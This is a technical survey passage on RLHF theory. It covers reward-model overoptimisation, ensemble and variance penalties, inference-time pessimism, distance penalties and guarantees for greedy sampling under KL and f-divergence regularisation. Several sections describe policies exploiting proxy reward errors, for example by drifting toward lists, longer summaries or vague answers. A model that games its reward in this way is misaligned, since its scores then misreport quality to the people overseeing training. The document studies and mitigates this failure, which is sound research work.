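PEPO outputs a sampling procedure that runs several policies together rather than a single trained model. Developers can use it as the last stage of training, but it doesn't give them a checkpoint from which to start another stage.

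## Uncertainty penalties on reward models

Developers who train a separate reward model can also apply pessimism directly to its scores. To prevent reward overoptimisation, they estimate how uncertain each score is, subtract a penalty based on that uncertainty, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Researchers had measured reward overoptimisation before most of the theory for fixed comparisons existed.

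### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human labellers would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of them to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

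The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaks at n = 100, it therefore takes about five million samples to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

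Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data gave higher gold scores. In these experiments, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. Optimisation improves the true reward by half the gain in proxy score, but a higher score still means a higher expected reward. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being larger for some responses than for others, in which case an uncertainty penalty can help.

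*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. The formula has half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the starting policy is at most

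s √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only so far above the mean. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

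They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

### Penalising disagreement

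Reward models trained from different random seeds tend to agree on familiar responses and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five such models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

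| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.8 from four, 3.0 from one | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| R | 1.5 from four, 0.5 from one | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

Averaging the scores ranks Q above P because one model overestimates Q, while taking the lowest score and penalizing variance both reject Q. Taking the lowest score also rejects R because of a single low score, but the variance penalty still ranks R first.

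Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In half of the experimental conditions, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The ensemble members trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Neither pessimistic rule showed overoptimisation, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy.

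In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 (η = 100) prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 (η = 5), which lowered its final score. Penalising uncertain rewards thus allowed the policy to move farther from the reference.

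This seems to have happened because optimising the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimised the mean, but only to about 1.2 times under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

### Errors that every member shares

The gold model in these experiments both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias in it counted as correct. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

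Preference comparisons don't determine the absolute level of each model's rewards, so a minimum or variance across models could reflect arbitrary shifts. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that kept the sum of the two rewards in each pair near zero.

The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but scored optimised responses differently. On a summarisation task, the largest models scored their own best-of-64 choices an average of 2.21 higher than a single sample. Models with the same pretraining scored those choices 1.96 higher and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 higher, so comparing only models that share pretraining would miss part of the error.

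With the same task and sample size, single reward models gave an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. Ensembles that used the mean score gave 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90.0% with different pretraining. With different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5%, and taking the lowest score gave 88.3%. Pessimism did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models.

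Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The table shows a larger T5 evaluator's scores on a dialogue task for policies trained against the smallest reward models.

| η | Single model | Shared pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
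| 40 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At η = 10, the ensembles made little difference. At η = 40, the ensemble with different pretraining prevented most of the collapse, though the score still fell. Subtracting the standard deviation made this ensemble worse at all three settings, but slightly helped the ensemble with shared pretraining at η = 20 and 40. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging diverse models rather than from pessimism. Coste and colleagues found that pessimism helped more with noisy labels, which also made their models disagree more from the start.

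No rule can penalise an error that all members make. If all five models scored response Q at 3.0, its variance would be zero and every rule would choose it. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In the dialogue task, the share of responses written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50% with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

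They explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that epistemic neural networks, which can help choose informative comparisons, may have the same weakness.

Later work has mainly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output heads and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a network, resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles of linear heads. In both designs, the ensemble members share a pretrained network, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will also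 share many errors.

### Deriving the penalty from the KL strength

Coste and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the strength of the KL penalty. They replace a response's single reward with a distribution p over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary then chooses a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost for departing from p. The response's effective reward is the minimum over Q of

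(average reward under Q) + (1/η) × KL(Q ‖ p).

This has the same structure as the KL-regularised objective for policies, except that the adversary wants low rewards. The solution therefore resembles a Gibbs policy, with Q proportional to p × exp(−ηr). Substituting it gives an effective reward of

−(1/η) log( average of e^(−ηr) under p ).

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(−ηr) is e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2), so the effective reward is

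μ − ησ²/2.

The adversary lowers the average reward by ησ², and the penalty for doing so adds half of that back. The net reduction is ησ²/2, which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = η/2.

Suppose one response has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while another has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The last two columns show how often the Gibbs policy would choose the first, more uncertain response if these were the only two responses and the reference policy gave them equal probability.

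| η | Uncertain response | Better-measured response | Uncertain response chosen, no penalty | Uncertain response chosen, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.80 | 0.85 | 73% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.895 | 52.5% | 48.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.8995 | 50.2% | 50.2% |

The cautious choice has the higher effective reward when η is above about 0.57, as at η = 1 and η = 10. Below that, as at η = 0.1, the uncertain response ranks higher, but the KL penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference that the ranking hardly matters.

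The other two ensemble rules are limiting cases of the general formula. The effective reward approaches the mean score as η approaches zero, and the lowest score as η grows. Between these extremes, the normal approximation can be too pessimistic. If eight of ten models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0, both formulas give about 0.7 at η = 1. At η = 10, the general formula gives 0.16, while the normal approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

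Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version by treating e^(ηr), up to a constant factor, as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over the possible rewards. When the reward is normally distributed, the adjusted reward is μ + ησ²/2, the same adjustment with the opposite sign. The choice between a bonus and a penalty therefore depends on whether the learner averages over its uncertainty in this way or guards against an adversary.

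The claim that the KL strength determines the penalty assumes that the coefficient limiting how far the policy moves equals the one limiting the adversary. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they could differ. At η = 100, the formula prescribes λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues obtained good results with λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but they present no experiments that test the prescribed value.

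The formula also does not always give a lower confidence bound. For a normal distribution, a 97.5% lower bound subtracts 1.96σ. The variance penalty is that large only if η is at least 6.5 when σ = 0.6, or at least 39 when σ = 0.1. Guarantees for fixed data that require the penalised reward to lie below the true reward therefore do not automatically apply. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

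### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy, but a larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it has overestimated. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, quantify this. Let e² be the reward model's mean squared error over responses from the reference policy, and let C* be the average of π/π_ref over responses from a good comparison policy π. If R_max is the largest possible reward, the loss relative to π is at most of order

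R_max C* / n + e√n,

up to logarithmic factors, once n is large enough relative to C*. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because it is also more likely to contain a bad response with a high score.

Even with the best n, best-of-n sampling can have a loss of order e^(2/3), where e is the error, while the best possible rate is of order e. Ignoring constants and coverage, an error of 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.046 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. Best-of-n sampling reaches order e when n is well chosen and π/π_ref is bounded by a modest number for every response.

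Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty behind χPO when the model answers a prompt. It first samples n responses and finds a threshold λ for which the average of

w(y) = the larger of 0 and η( r̂(x, y) − λ )

equals 1. It then samples new candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to w, returning the first one it accepts. If it accepts none of n candidates, it returns one further sample. The weight w is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, so it grows only linearly with the estimated reward.

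In the three-response example, suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. At η = 10, λ is 0.414 and the weights are 0.86, 1.86 and 5.86. With an accurate threshold and enough candidates, the pessimistic method returns C 5.9% of the time. Best-of-n returns C 63% of the time at n = 100 and almost always at n = 1,000. If C's true reward is 0, best-of-1,000 has an expected reward near 0, compared with 0.49 for the pessimistic method and 0.50 for the reference policy. If C's true reward is 1.0, best-of-1,000 has an expected reward near 1.0, compared with 0.55 for the pessimistic method.

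The pessimistic method's loss is at most of order

e√C* + C*/η + ηe².

Setting η = √C*/e makes all three terms equal and achieves the best possible rate. For a fixed η, the bound still holds as n increases, so n mainly affects the amount of compute needed. The developer still has to choose η, and the best value depends on C* and e, which are usually unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several language models and an imperfect reward model. Best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. With the pessimistic method, both accuracy and estimated reward levelled off. The pessimistic method's performance was essentially monotonic in n for any fixed η, but good results depended on tuning η.

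### Distance from familiar responses

The chi-squared penalty depends only on probabilities, so it can restrain a policy even when every reward model agrees. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead measure distance in the reward model's internal representation. To remove irrelevant features that the policy could exploit, they train this representation as an information bottleneck, which keeps information that predicts people's choices and discards as much of the rest as possible.

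Miao and colleagues found that overoptimised responses lay far from those of the supervised model in this space. They measured the gap by Mahalanobis distance:

√( (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) ),

where h is the response's representation, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's responses. A gap of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where those responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 1. Their method, IBL, subtracts a penalty for this distance during reinforcement learning. They state that it is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the representation space.

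The confidence width for linear rewards, c√(zᵀV⁻¹z), helps explain the connection. If both responses in each of n comparisons come from the supervised model, then for a single prompt V is roughly 2nΣ. With the supervised model's average response as the baseline, z = h − m, and the width is about c/√(2n) times the Mahalanobis distance. To match the width, developers would therefore have to reduce the penalty's coefficient as they collected more comparisons, because the distance would not shrink on its own.

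Miao and colleagues observed the outlier pattern with four language models and 15 data sets. They also use the share of responses that are outliers at a chosen significance level as a diagnostic for when to stop training.

A distance penalty can catch some errors that an ensemble misses. If training turns nearly every answer into a list, the lists may be far from the supervised model's answers even though all the reward models score them highly. But the penalty can also discourage a useful new kind of response, and it works only if the representation used to measure distance preserves the relevant difference.

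Neither kind of penalty can detect a bias in the labels for common responses. Suppose people regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and the supervised model often writes both. The reward models will agree on the wrong ranking, and neither answer will be an outlier. More labels from the same people would shrink the confidence width around the wrong reward, making the penalty even smaller.

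## Greedy sampling in place of bonuses and penalties

Nearly all the bonuses and penalties described so far need some measure of uncertainty, which for a large model is often unreliable or takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that a learner with a KL penalty doesn't need one. They prove that greedy sampling, which uses the current estimate without adding a bonus or penalty, achieves logarithmic regret online and a sample complexity of order 1/ε offline. Both results hold for the Bradley-Terry model and for general preferences.

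### Two algorithms without confidence bounds

In each online round, the learner draws one response to a new prompt from its current policy and another from the reference policy, and a person chooses between them. The learner then uses maximum likelihood to fit rewards or win probabilities to all the comparisons so far. Without using a bonus or an enhancer, it sets its next policy to the Gibbs policy for the fitted rewards or, under general preferences, the Nash equilibrium for the fitted win probabilities.

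The reference policy supplies half of the responses, so exploration continues throughout the run. In the three-response example, the reference policy produces C in 1% of rounds even if C's estimated reward is low. At η = 1, the best policy would produce C only slightly more often, in 1.6% of rounds.

Wu and colleagues' regret bound includes only the loss of the learned policy, not the loss from the reference policy's responses. This omission doesn't matter when paid labellers make the comparisons, but it does when users see both responses. At η = 10 in the example, the reference policy's value is 0.083 below the best, so the average value of the two policies stays at least 0.04 below the best, however long the learner runs. Regret that included both responses would therefore grow in proportion to time.

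The offline algorithm is even simpler, since the learner fits rewards or win probabilities to the fixed data once and returns the corresponding Gibbs or equilibrium policy. With Bradley-Terry rewards, this is the ordinary RLHF recipe of a reward model and a KL penalty, so the theorem gives a guarantee for standard practice, provided that the learner solves both steps exactly and all candidate rewards lie between 0 and 1. DPO is designed to find the same policy but does not limit the rewards its policy implies, so the guarantee does not cover it.

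### Why candidate policies stay near the reference

The argument rests on a short lemma. For any reward f between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy satisfies

π_f(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) = e^(ηf(x, y)) / Z(x).

The numerator lies between 1 and e^η. Z(x) is the average of the same quantity over reference responses, so it lies in that range too. The ratio is therefore between e^(−η) and e^η. At η = 1, for example, every candidate policy generates C between 0.37% and 2.7% of the time, whatever the fitted rewards.

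An ordinary bandit has no such limit, which is why a greedy learner there can stop pulling the best arm altogether.

The Bradley-Terry version of the lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under general preferences, this range holds automatically, because the equilibrium policy has the Gibbs form with a win probability in place of the reward. The lemma therefore applies even when one response beats another almost every time, which the Bradley-Terry version excludes.

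### The step that optimism used to do

With or without a bonus, the KL-regularised loss in a round is at most η times the mean squared error of the learner's reward under some policy π_s between the best policy and the learner's own, π_t. Comparisons leave the level of the rewards unknown, so Wu and colleagues first shift the fitted reward until its average error over reference responses is zero. This doesn't change the policy. The error for a response y is then the average, over reference responses y′, of

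D(x, y, y′) = the error in the estimated reward gap between y and y′.

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which gives

loss ≤ η × (average of D² with y from π_s and y′ from π_ref).

The reference policy also supplies the second response because it serves as the baseline here. In the comparisons that the learner collects, y′ already comes from the right policy, but y comes from π_t instead of π_s.

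In the proof by Zhao and colleagues, optimism closes this gap, because overestimating every reward makes the mean squared error largest at the learner's own policy. A greedy estimate can be too low, so that step fails. Wu and colleagues use the lemma twice instead. A response is at most e^η times as likely under π_s as under the reference policy, and at most e^η times as likely under the reference policy as under π_t. Therefore

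loss ≤ η e^(2η) × (average of D² over the pairs that the learner collects).

The learner can still underestimate a response, but its own policy must keep producing that response at a reasonable rate. Suppose it estimates C's reward as 0.5 instead of 1.0 at η = 1. It then writes C 0.99% of the time and loses only 0.0015. The best policy writes C 1.62% of the time, about 1.6 times as often, which is well within the factor of 7.4 that the proof allows.

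The rest of the proof resembles the optimistic one. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 4e log(NT/δ) times the squared pairwise uncertainty, where N is the number of candidate rewards and e is the base of natural logarithms. The squared uncertainties along the run add up to at most the eluder dimension d, so total regret is at most

4η e^(2η+1) × d log(NT/δ).

Confidence widths appear in this argument, but only in the analysis. The learner never has to compute them.

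### When the opponent also changes

General preferences need an extra step because a policy's loss depends on the opponent that exploits it best. Wu and colleagues fix that opponent and compare the learned policy with the best reply to it. This reply scores at least as well against the opponent as the equilibrium policy does, so its lead over the learned policy is at least as large as the loss. With the opponent fixed, the chance of beating it acts as an ordinary reward, so the squared-error bound applies.

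The learned policy, however, is the Gibbs policy for the fitted chance of beating itself rather than that opponent. The error in its "reward" therefore has two parts, one from wrong win probabilities and one from optimising against the wrong opponent.

The lemma also helps to control the second part. The learned policy and the opponent are both best replies to the learned policy, the first under the fitted preferences and the second under the true ones. Both have the Gibbs form and differ only because the fitted preferences differ from the true ones, so they converge as the estimates improve. Bounding the difference between them requires several more changes of policy, each of which introduces another factor of e^η.

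### The four guarantees

Offline, the proof changes policies in a similar way, but it ends at the data instead of the learner's own policy. This introduces a coverage term C_ref, the largest value over prompts and pairs of responses of

π_ref(y₁) π_ref(y₂) / [μ₁(y₁) μ₂(y₂)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second responses in the data. When the reference policy generated the data and the sample reflects its probabilities exactly, C_ref is 1.

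The table gives the bounds from the proofs. N is the number of candidate rewards or win-probability functions, one of which must be the true one.

| Setting | Preferences | Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Bradley-Terry | Regret | 4η e^(2η+1) d log(NT/δ) |
| Online | General | Regret | 4η e^(3η) (4η² e^(6η) + 1) d log(NT/δ) |
| Offline | Bradley-Terry | Comparisons for a loss of ε | 6η e^(2η+1) C_ref log(N/δ) / ε |
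| Offline | General | Comparisons for a loss of ε | 8η (e^(2η) + 4η² e^(8η)) C_ref log(N/δ) / ε |

The paper's main text gives the exponential factor in both online bounds as e^η, but the appendix derives the larger factors shown here.

These bounds require many more comparisons for general preferences than for Bradley-Terry preferences. With η = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and C_ref = 1, the offline theorem requires about 20,000 comparisons for Bradley-Terry preferences and 16 million for general ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from the term for the changing opponent.

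The constants in the Bradley-Terry bounds are not exact. In the offline proof, only the first response changes policy, so a factor of e^η would be enough where Wu and colleagues use e^(2η). But both proofs appear to miss a square when they convert errors in win probabilities into errors in reward gaps. The slope of the logistic curve is at least 1/(2e) in the relevant range, so the squared errors can grow by a factor of up to 4e², while the proofs use 2e. Correcting this would make both constants about 5.4 times as large. Neither change would affect how the bounds depend on T or ε.

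### Comparison with optimism and pessimism

For Bradley-Terry preferences, greedy sampling matches the best earlier rates. For general preferences, it improves them.

| Setting | Preferences | Earlier method | Samples, earlier method | Samples, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Bradley-Terry | Bonus in the main policy's reward | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Online | General | Second policy chosen for uncertainty | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
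| Offline | Bradley-Terry | Penalised reward | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Offline | General | Pessimism | 1/ε² | 1/ε |

The first row refers to Zhao and colleagues, whose theorem uses numeric rewards rather than comparisons. The results for general preferences come from Ye and colleagues, and the penalised reward comes from Zhao, Ji and colleagues. In the third row, the penalised method needs data that cover the best policy, while C_ref measures coverage of the reference policy.

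The improvement for general preferences comes from using the curvature of the KL-regularised objective, which Ye and colleagues' proof does not do. It doesn't show that optimism was limiting their method. The improvement also appears only for small ε, below about 0.003 when η = 1, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and there are a million candidates. With the same values, the greedy bound requires about 480 million comparisons for a loss of 0.1, while Ye and colleagues' bound requires nearly 15 million. Neither bound predicts which method would learn faster in practice.

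Greedy sampling has a clearer advantage in computation, because the learner only has to fit one function. Under general preferences, the learner must still find a Nash equilibrium, which has no closed form. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues found the equilibrium by repeatedly replacing the current policy with the Gibbs policy that treats a response's chance of beating the current policy as its reward. This is easy with a handful of responses but would be a substantial task for a language model.

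Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential factor in η is the drawback of the simpler greedy method, and they leave open whether a better proof could remove it. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* later improved the greedy bound in another respect, by removing its explicit dependence on the eluder dimension when regularisation is strong enough.

### Simulations with six responses

Wu and colleagues tested the online algorithm on small artificial problems. Each had six fixed actions, which stood in for responses, and a new random prompt in every round. Prompts and actions were vectors of five numbers. A 5 × 5 matrix determined the Bradley-Terry rewards, and a 5 × 5 × 5 array determined the general preferences. They set η to 1 in the main comparison and repeated each experiment five times.

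For Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimistic learner added a bonus equal to 0.3 or 0.5 times the width of each action's features relative to the reference policy's average. Like greedy sampling, it drew its second response from the reference policy, so the two methods differed only in the bonus. For general preferences, the enhancer was too difficult to compute, so Wu and colleagues used a tournament instead. They drew one or three candidates from the learned policy and used the winner as the second response. With one candidate, this meant drawing both responses from the learned policy.

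Regret grew similarly for all methods. Greedy sampling ended with slightly higher cumulative regret than the optimistic methods, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its worse constant. Greedy sampling converged in all further runs with η set to 1, 2 and 3.

These problems favour greedy sampling. By the lemma, if the reference policy is uniform, every candidate policy at η = 1 gives each of the six responses a probability of at least 6%, so the learner soon has comparisons involving all of them. The experiment doesn't include the harder case, where the reference policy almost never produces the good responses. As described, the Bradley-Terry problems would have rewards averaging about 3, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes, so Wu and colleagues may have rescaled them. They did not train a language model, and they call for large-scale experiments that compare greedy sampling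 with other methods.

### Bonuses under other penalties

The same group extended its analysis beyond KL in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. There, Wu, Shi and colleagues study penalties that average f(π/π_ref) over reference responses for a convex function f. The best policy for a reward r is then

π_r(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × h( η [r(x, y) − λ(x)] ),

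where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL, h is an exponential and the formula gives the Gibbs policy. The theory covers penalties under which every response keeps some probability, which excludes total variation and the pure chi-squared divergence.

Their first algorithm is the optimistic one whose bonus uses the current policy as a baseline. Its regret is logarithmic for every penalty the theory covers, but the bound contains a factor that depends on f. This factor is the largest value of h′/h, which measures how sensitive a response's log probability is to its reward. The table shows h′/h for a response whose probability is u times its reference probability.

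| Penalty | h′/h | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 1/(1 + 2u) | Below 1 |
| KL plus forward KL | u/(1 + u) | Below 1 |
| Forward KL | u | At least 1 |

Forward KL can make the factor u very large. In the three-response example at η = 10, the best policy under forward KL writes C about 80% of the time, so u is about 80 for C. If the reference policy wrote C once in a million attempts, the best policy would still write it about 80% of the time, and u would be about 800,000. Forward KL therefore provides no limit like e^η that holds for every reference policy, and the argument for greedy sampling does not apply to it.

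Each regret bound measures loss against the best policy under its own penalty, so the smaller factors in the second and third rows do not by themselves mean that those penalties are better.

### Sampling where the policy is sensitive

The second algorithm avoids computing uncertainty. A small error in a response's estimated reward changes the response's probability roughly in proportion to π_ref × h′, apart from a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Wu, Shi and colleagues therefore explore with a policy π′ proportional to

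π_ref(y given x) × h′( η [r̂(x, y) − λ(x)] ).

Under KL, h′ equals h and π′ is the greedy policy. Adding a chi-squared term makes π′ flatter than the learned policy. For example, if the learned policy makes one response eight times as likely as the reference policy does and leaves another's probability unchanged, π′ favours the first by a factor of only 1.4, relative to their reference probabilities.

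If an early estimate is badly wrong, h′ can be close to zero for a response that needs more data. The algorithm therefore also uses two variants of π′, one multiplied by e^(r̂) and the other by e^(−r̂). In some rounds, it draws both responses from π′. In the others, it draws one from each variant, so the learner compares a response it probably overrates with one it may underrate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mixing formula uses the variants in 50% to 56% of rounds. Under KL, the variants are the Gibbs policies for the same reward with η + 1 and η − 1 in place of η.

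This mixture selects each pair with a probability proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities under π′, divided by the slope of the logistic curve at their estimated reward gap. Pairs on the flatter parts of the curve provide less information per comparison, so the learner samples them more often to compensate. The reward estimate is then most precise in the directions where errors would reduce the policy's value most. Feng and colleagues earlier proposed a scheme of this kind for KL alone.

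The final policy's loss is then guaranteed to fall like d/T, where d is now the number of reward parameters. For d = 10, the chance that the loss exceeds 3Cd/T, where C is a constant, is at most about 1% once T is large enough. The theorem gives no bound on how large T must be or on regret during training. It also assumes that the estimates converge to the true reward, which is much of what exploration is supposed to achieve. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the logarithmic regret bound for the algorithm with a bonus.

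In simulations with ten actions and 25 reward parameters, the derivative-based algorithm nevertheless did better than the optimistic one, which used a bonus weight of 0.1. Wu, Shi and colleagues used the two mixed penalties from the table and included greedy and uniform sampling as baselines. Greedy sampling was again competitive, although they prove no bound for it under these penalties. They attribute its performance to the randomness of the learned policy, which explores somewhat without a bonus.

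## When greedy sampling is not enough

The guarantees for greedy sampling contain a factor that grows exponentially with η. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this factor is e^(2η). It is only 7.4 at η = 1, which Wu and colleagues used in their main simulations, but it grows to about 400 at η = 3 and 485 million at η = 10.

### How long a mistake can last

A greedy learner always has some chance of producing a good response, but that chance may be very small. Suppose the feedback is numeric, so the learner draws one response per round, never from the reference policy. In the three-response example, suppose the learner knows the rewards of A and B but estimates C's reward as 0 instead of 1.0.

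| η | e^(2η) | Average wait for C, in rounds | Regret during the wait | Comparisons in the offline bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 170 | 0.7 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 403 | 460 | 5 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 17,000 | 1,400 | 13 trillion |

The regret column is calculated on the assumption that one draw of C corrects the estimate. The last column is calculated from Wu and colleagues' Bradley-Terry theorem, with a million candidate rewards, a loss of 0.1, 95% confidence and data that cover the reference policy perfectly.

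The wait at η = 10 is long, but much shorter than e^(2η) would suggest. The best policy writes C about 9,600 times as often as the mistaken learner does, while the proof allows for a ratio of e^(2η), or about 485 million. The ratio can approach that limit only if C is so rare under the reference policy that even the best policy seldom writes it, and then the mistake does little harm. The bound is loose because it combines the largest possible ratio with the largest possible error.

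Without further assumptions, no proof can remove the exponential factor entirely, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose a common response always gives a reward of 0, a rare one always gives 1, and the reference policy generates the rare one with probability e^(−η). The best policy multiplies that probability by e^η before normalising, so it generates each response about half the time.

The learner considers two possible rewards for the rare response, 0 and 1. Both fit the data perfectly until it sees that response, so a greedy learner may use 0, which makes its policy the reference policy. The rare response then takes e^η rounds on average to appear, and each of those rounds adds about (log 2)/η to the regret. At η = 10, that is 22,000 rounds and a total regret of about 1,500. At η = 20, it is 485 million rounds and a regret of about 17 million. An optimistic learner would use a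 reward of 1 and find the rare response in about two rounds. Drawing a second response from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, only halves the greedy learner's wait.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* contains a lower bound of this kind for passive exploration. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the number of samples needed can be exponential in η. The initial wait grows exponentially with η, but for any fixed η it is a constant that matters less as the run gets longer. The bound is therefore consistent with the logarithmic regret of greedy sampling.

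Optimism needs fewer comparisons in this example, but it may not need less computation. A language model must find the rare response before it can write it half the time, and finding it by sampling from the reference policy would take 22,000 attempts on average at η = 10. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that a base model's poor coverage of good responses puts a lower limit on running time, even when an algorithm needs little feedback.

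### How large η is in practice

An η of 1 is very strong regularisation when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As η increases from zero, the KL divergence between the Gibbs policy and the reference policy grows at a rate of η times the variance of the reward. That variance is at most 1/4, so the divergence is at most η²/8, or 0.125 at η = 1. Picking the better of two samples can produce a larger divergence, 0.19.

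Published experiments use much larger values. Coste and colleagues used settings from 5 to 100, and Eisenstein and colleagues used 10 to 40. The KL coefficients that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT correspond to an η of 50 to 100. At η = 50, e^(2η) is already greater than 10^43.

The range of the rewards matters as much as η. If rewards span an interval of length R, the factor becomes e^(2ηR). Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the factor if the policy stays the same, because η must be divided by the same constant that multiplies the rewards. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the scale, since the difference between two rewards determines how often one response beats the other. The best response can beat the worst at most 73% of the time if the range is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. At η = 2, a range of 5 makes the factor 485 million.

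Under general preferences, the range is always 1, so only η matters.

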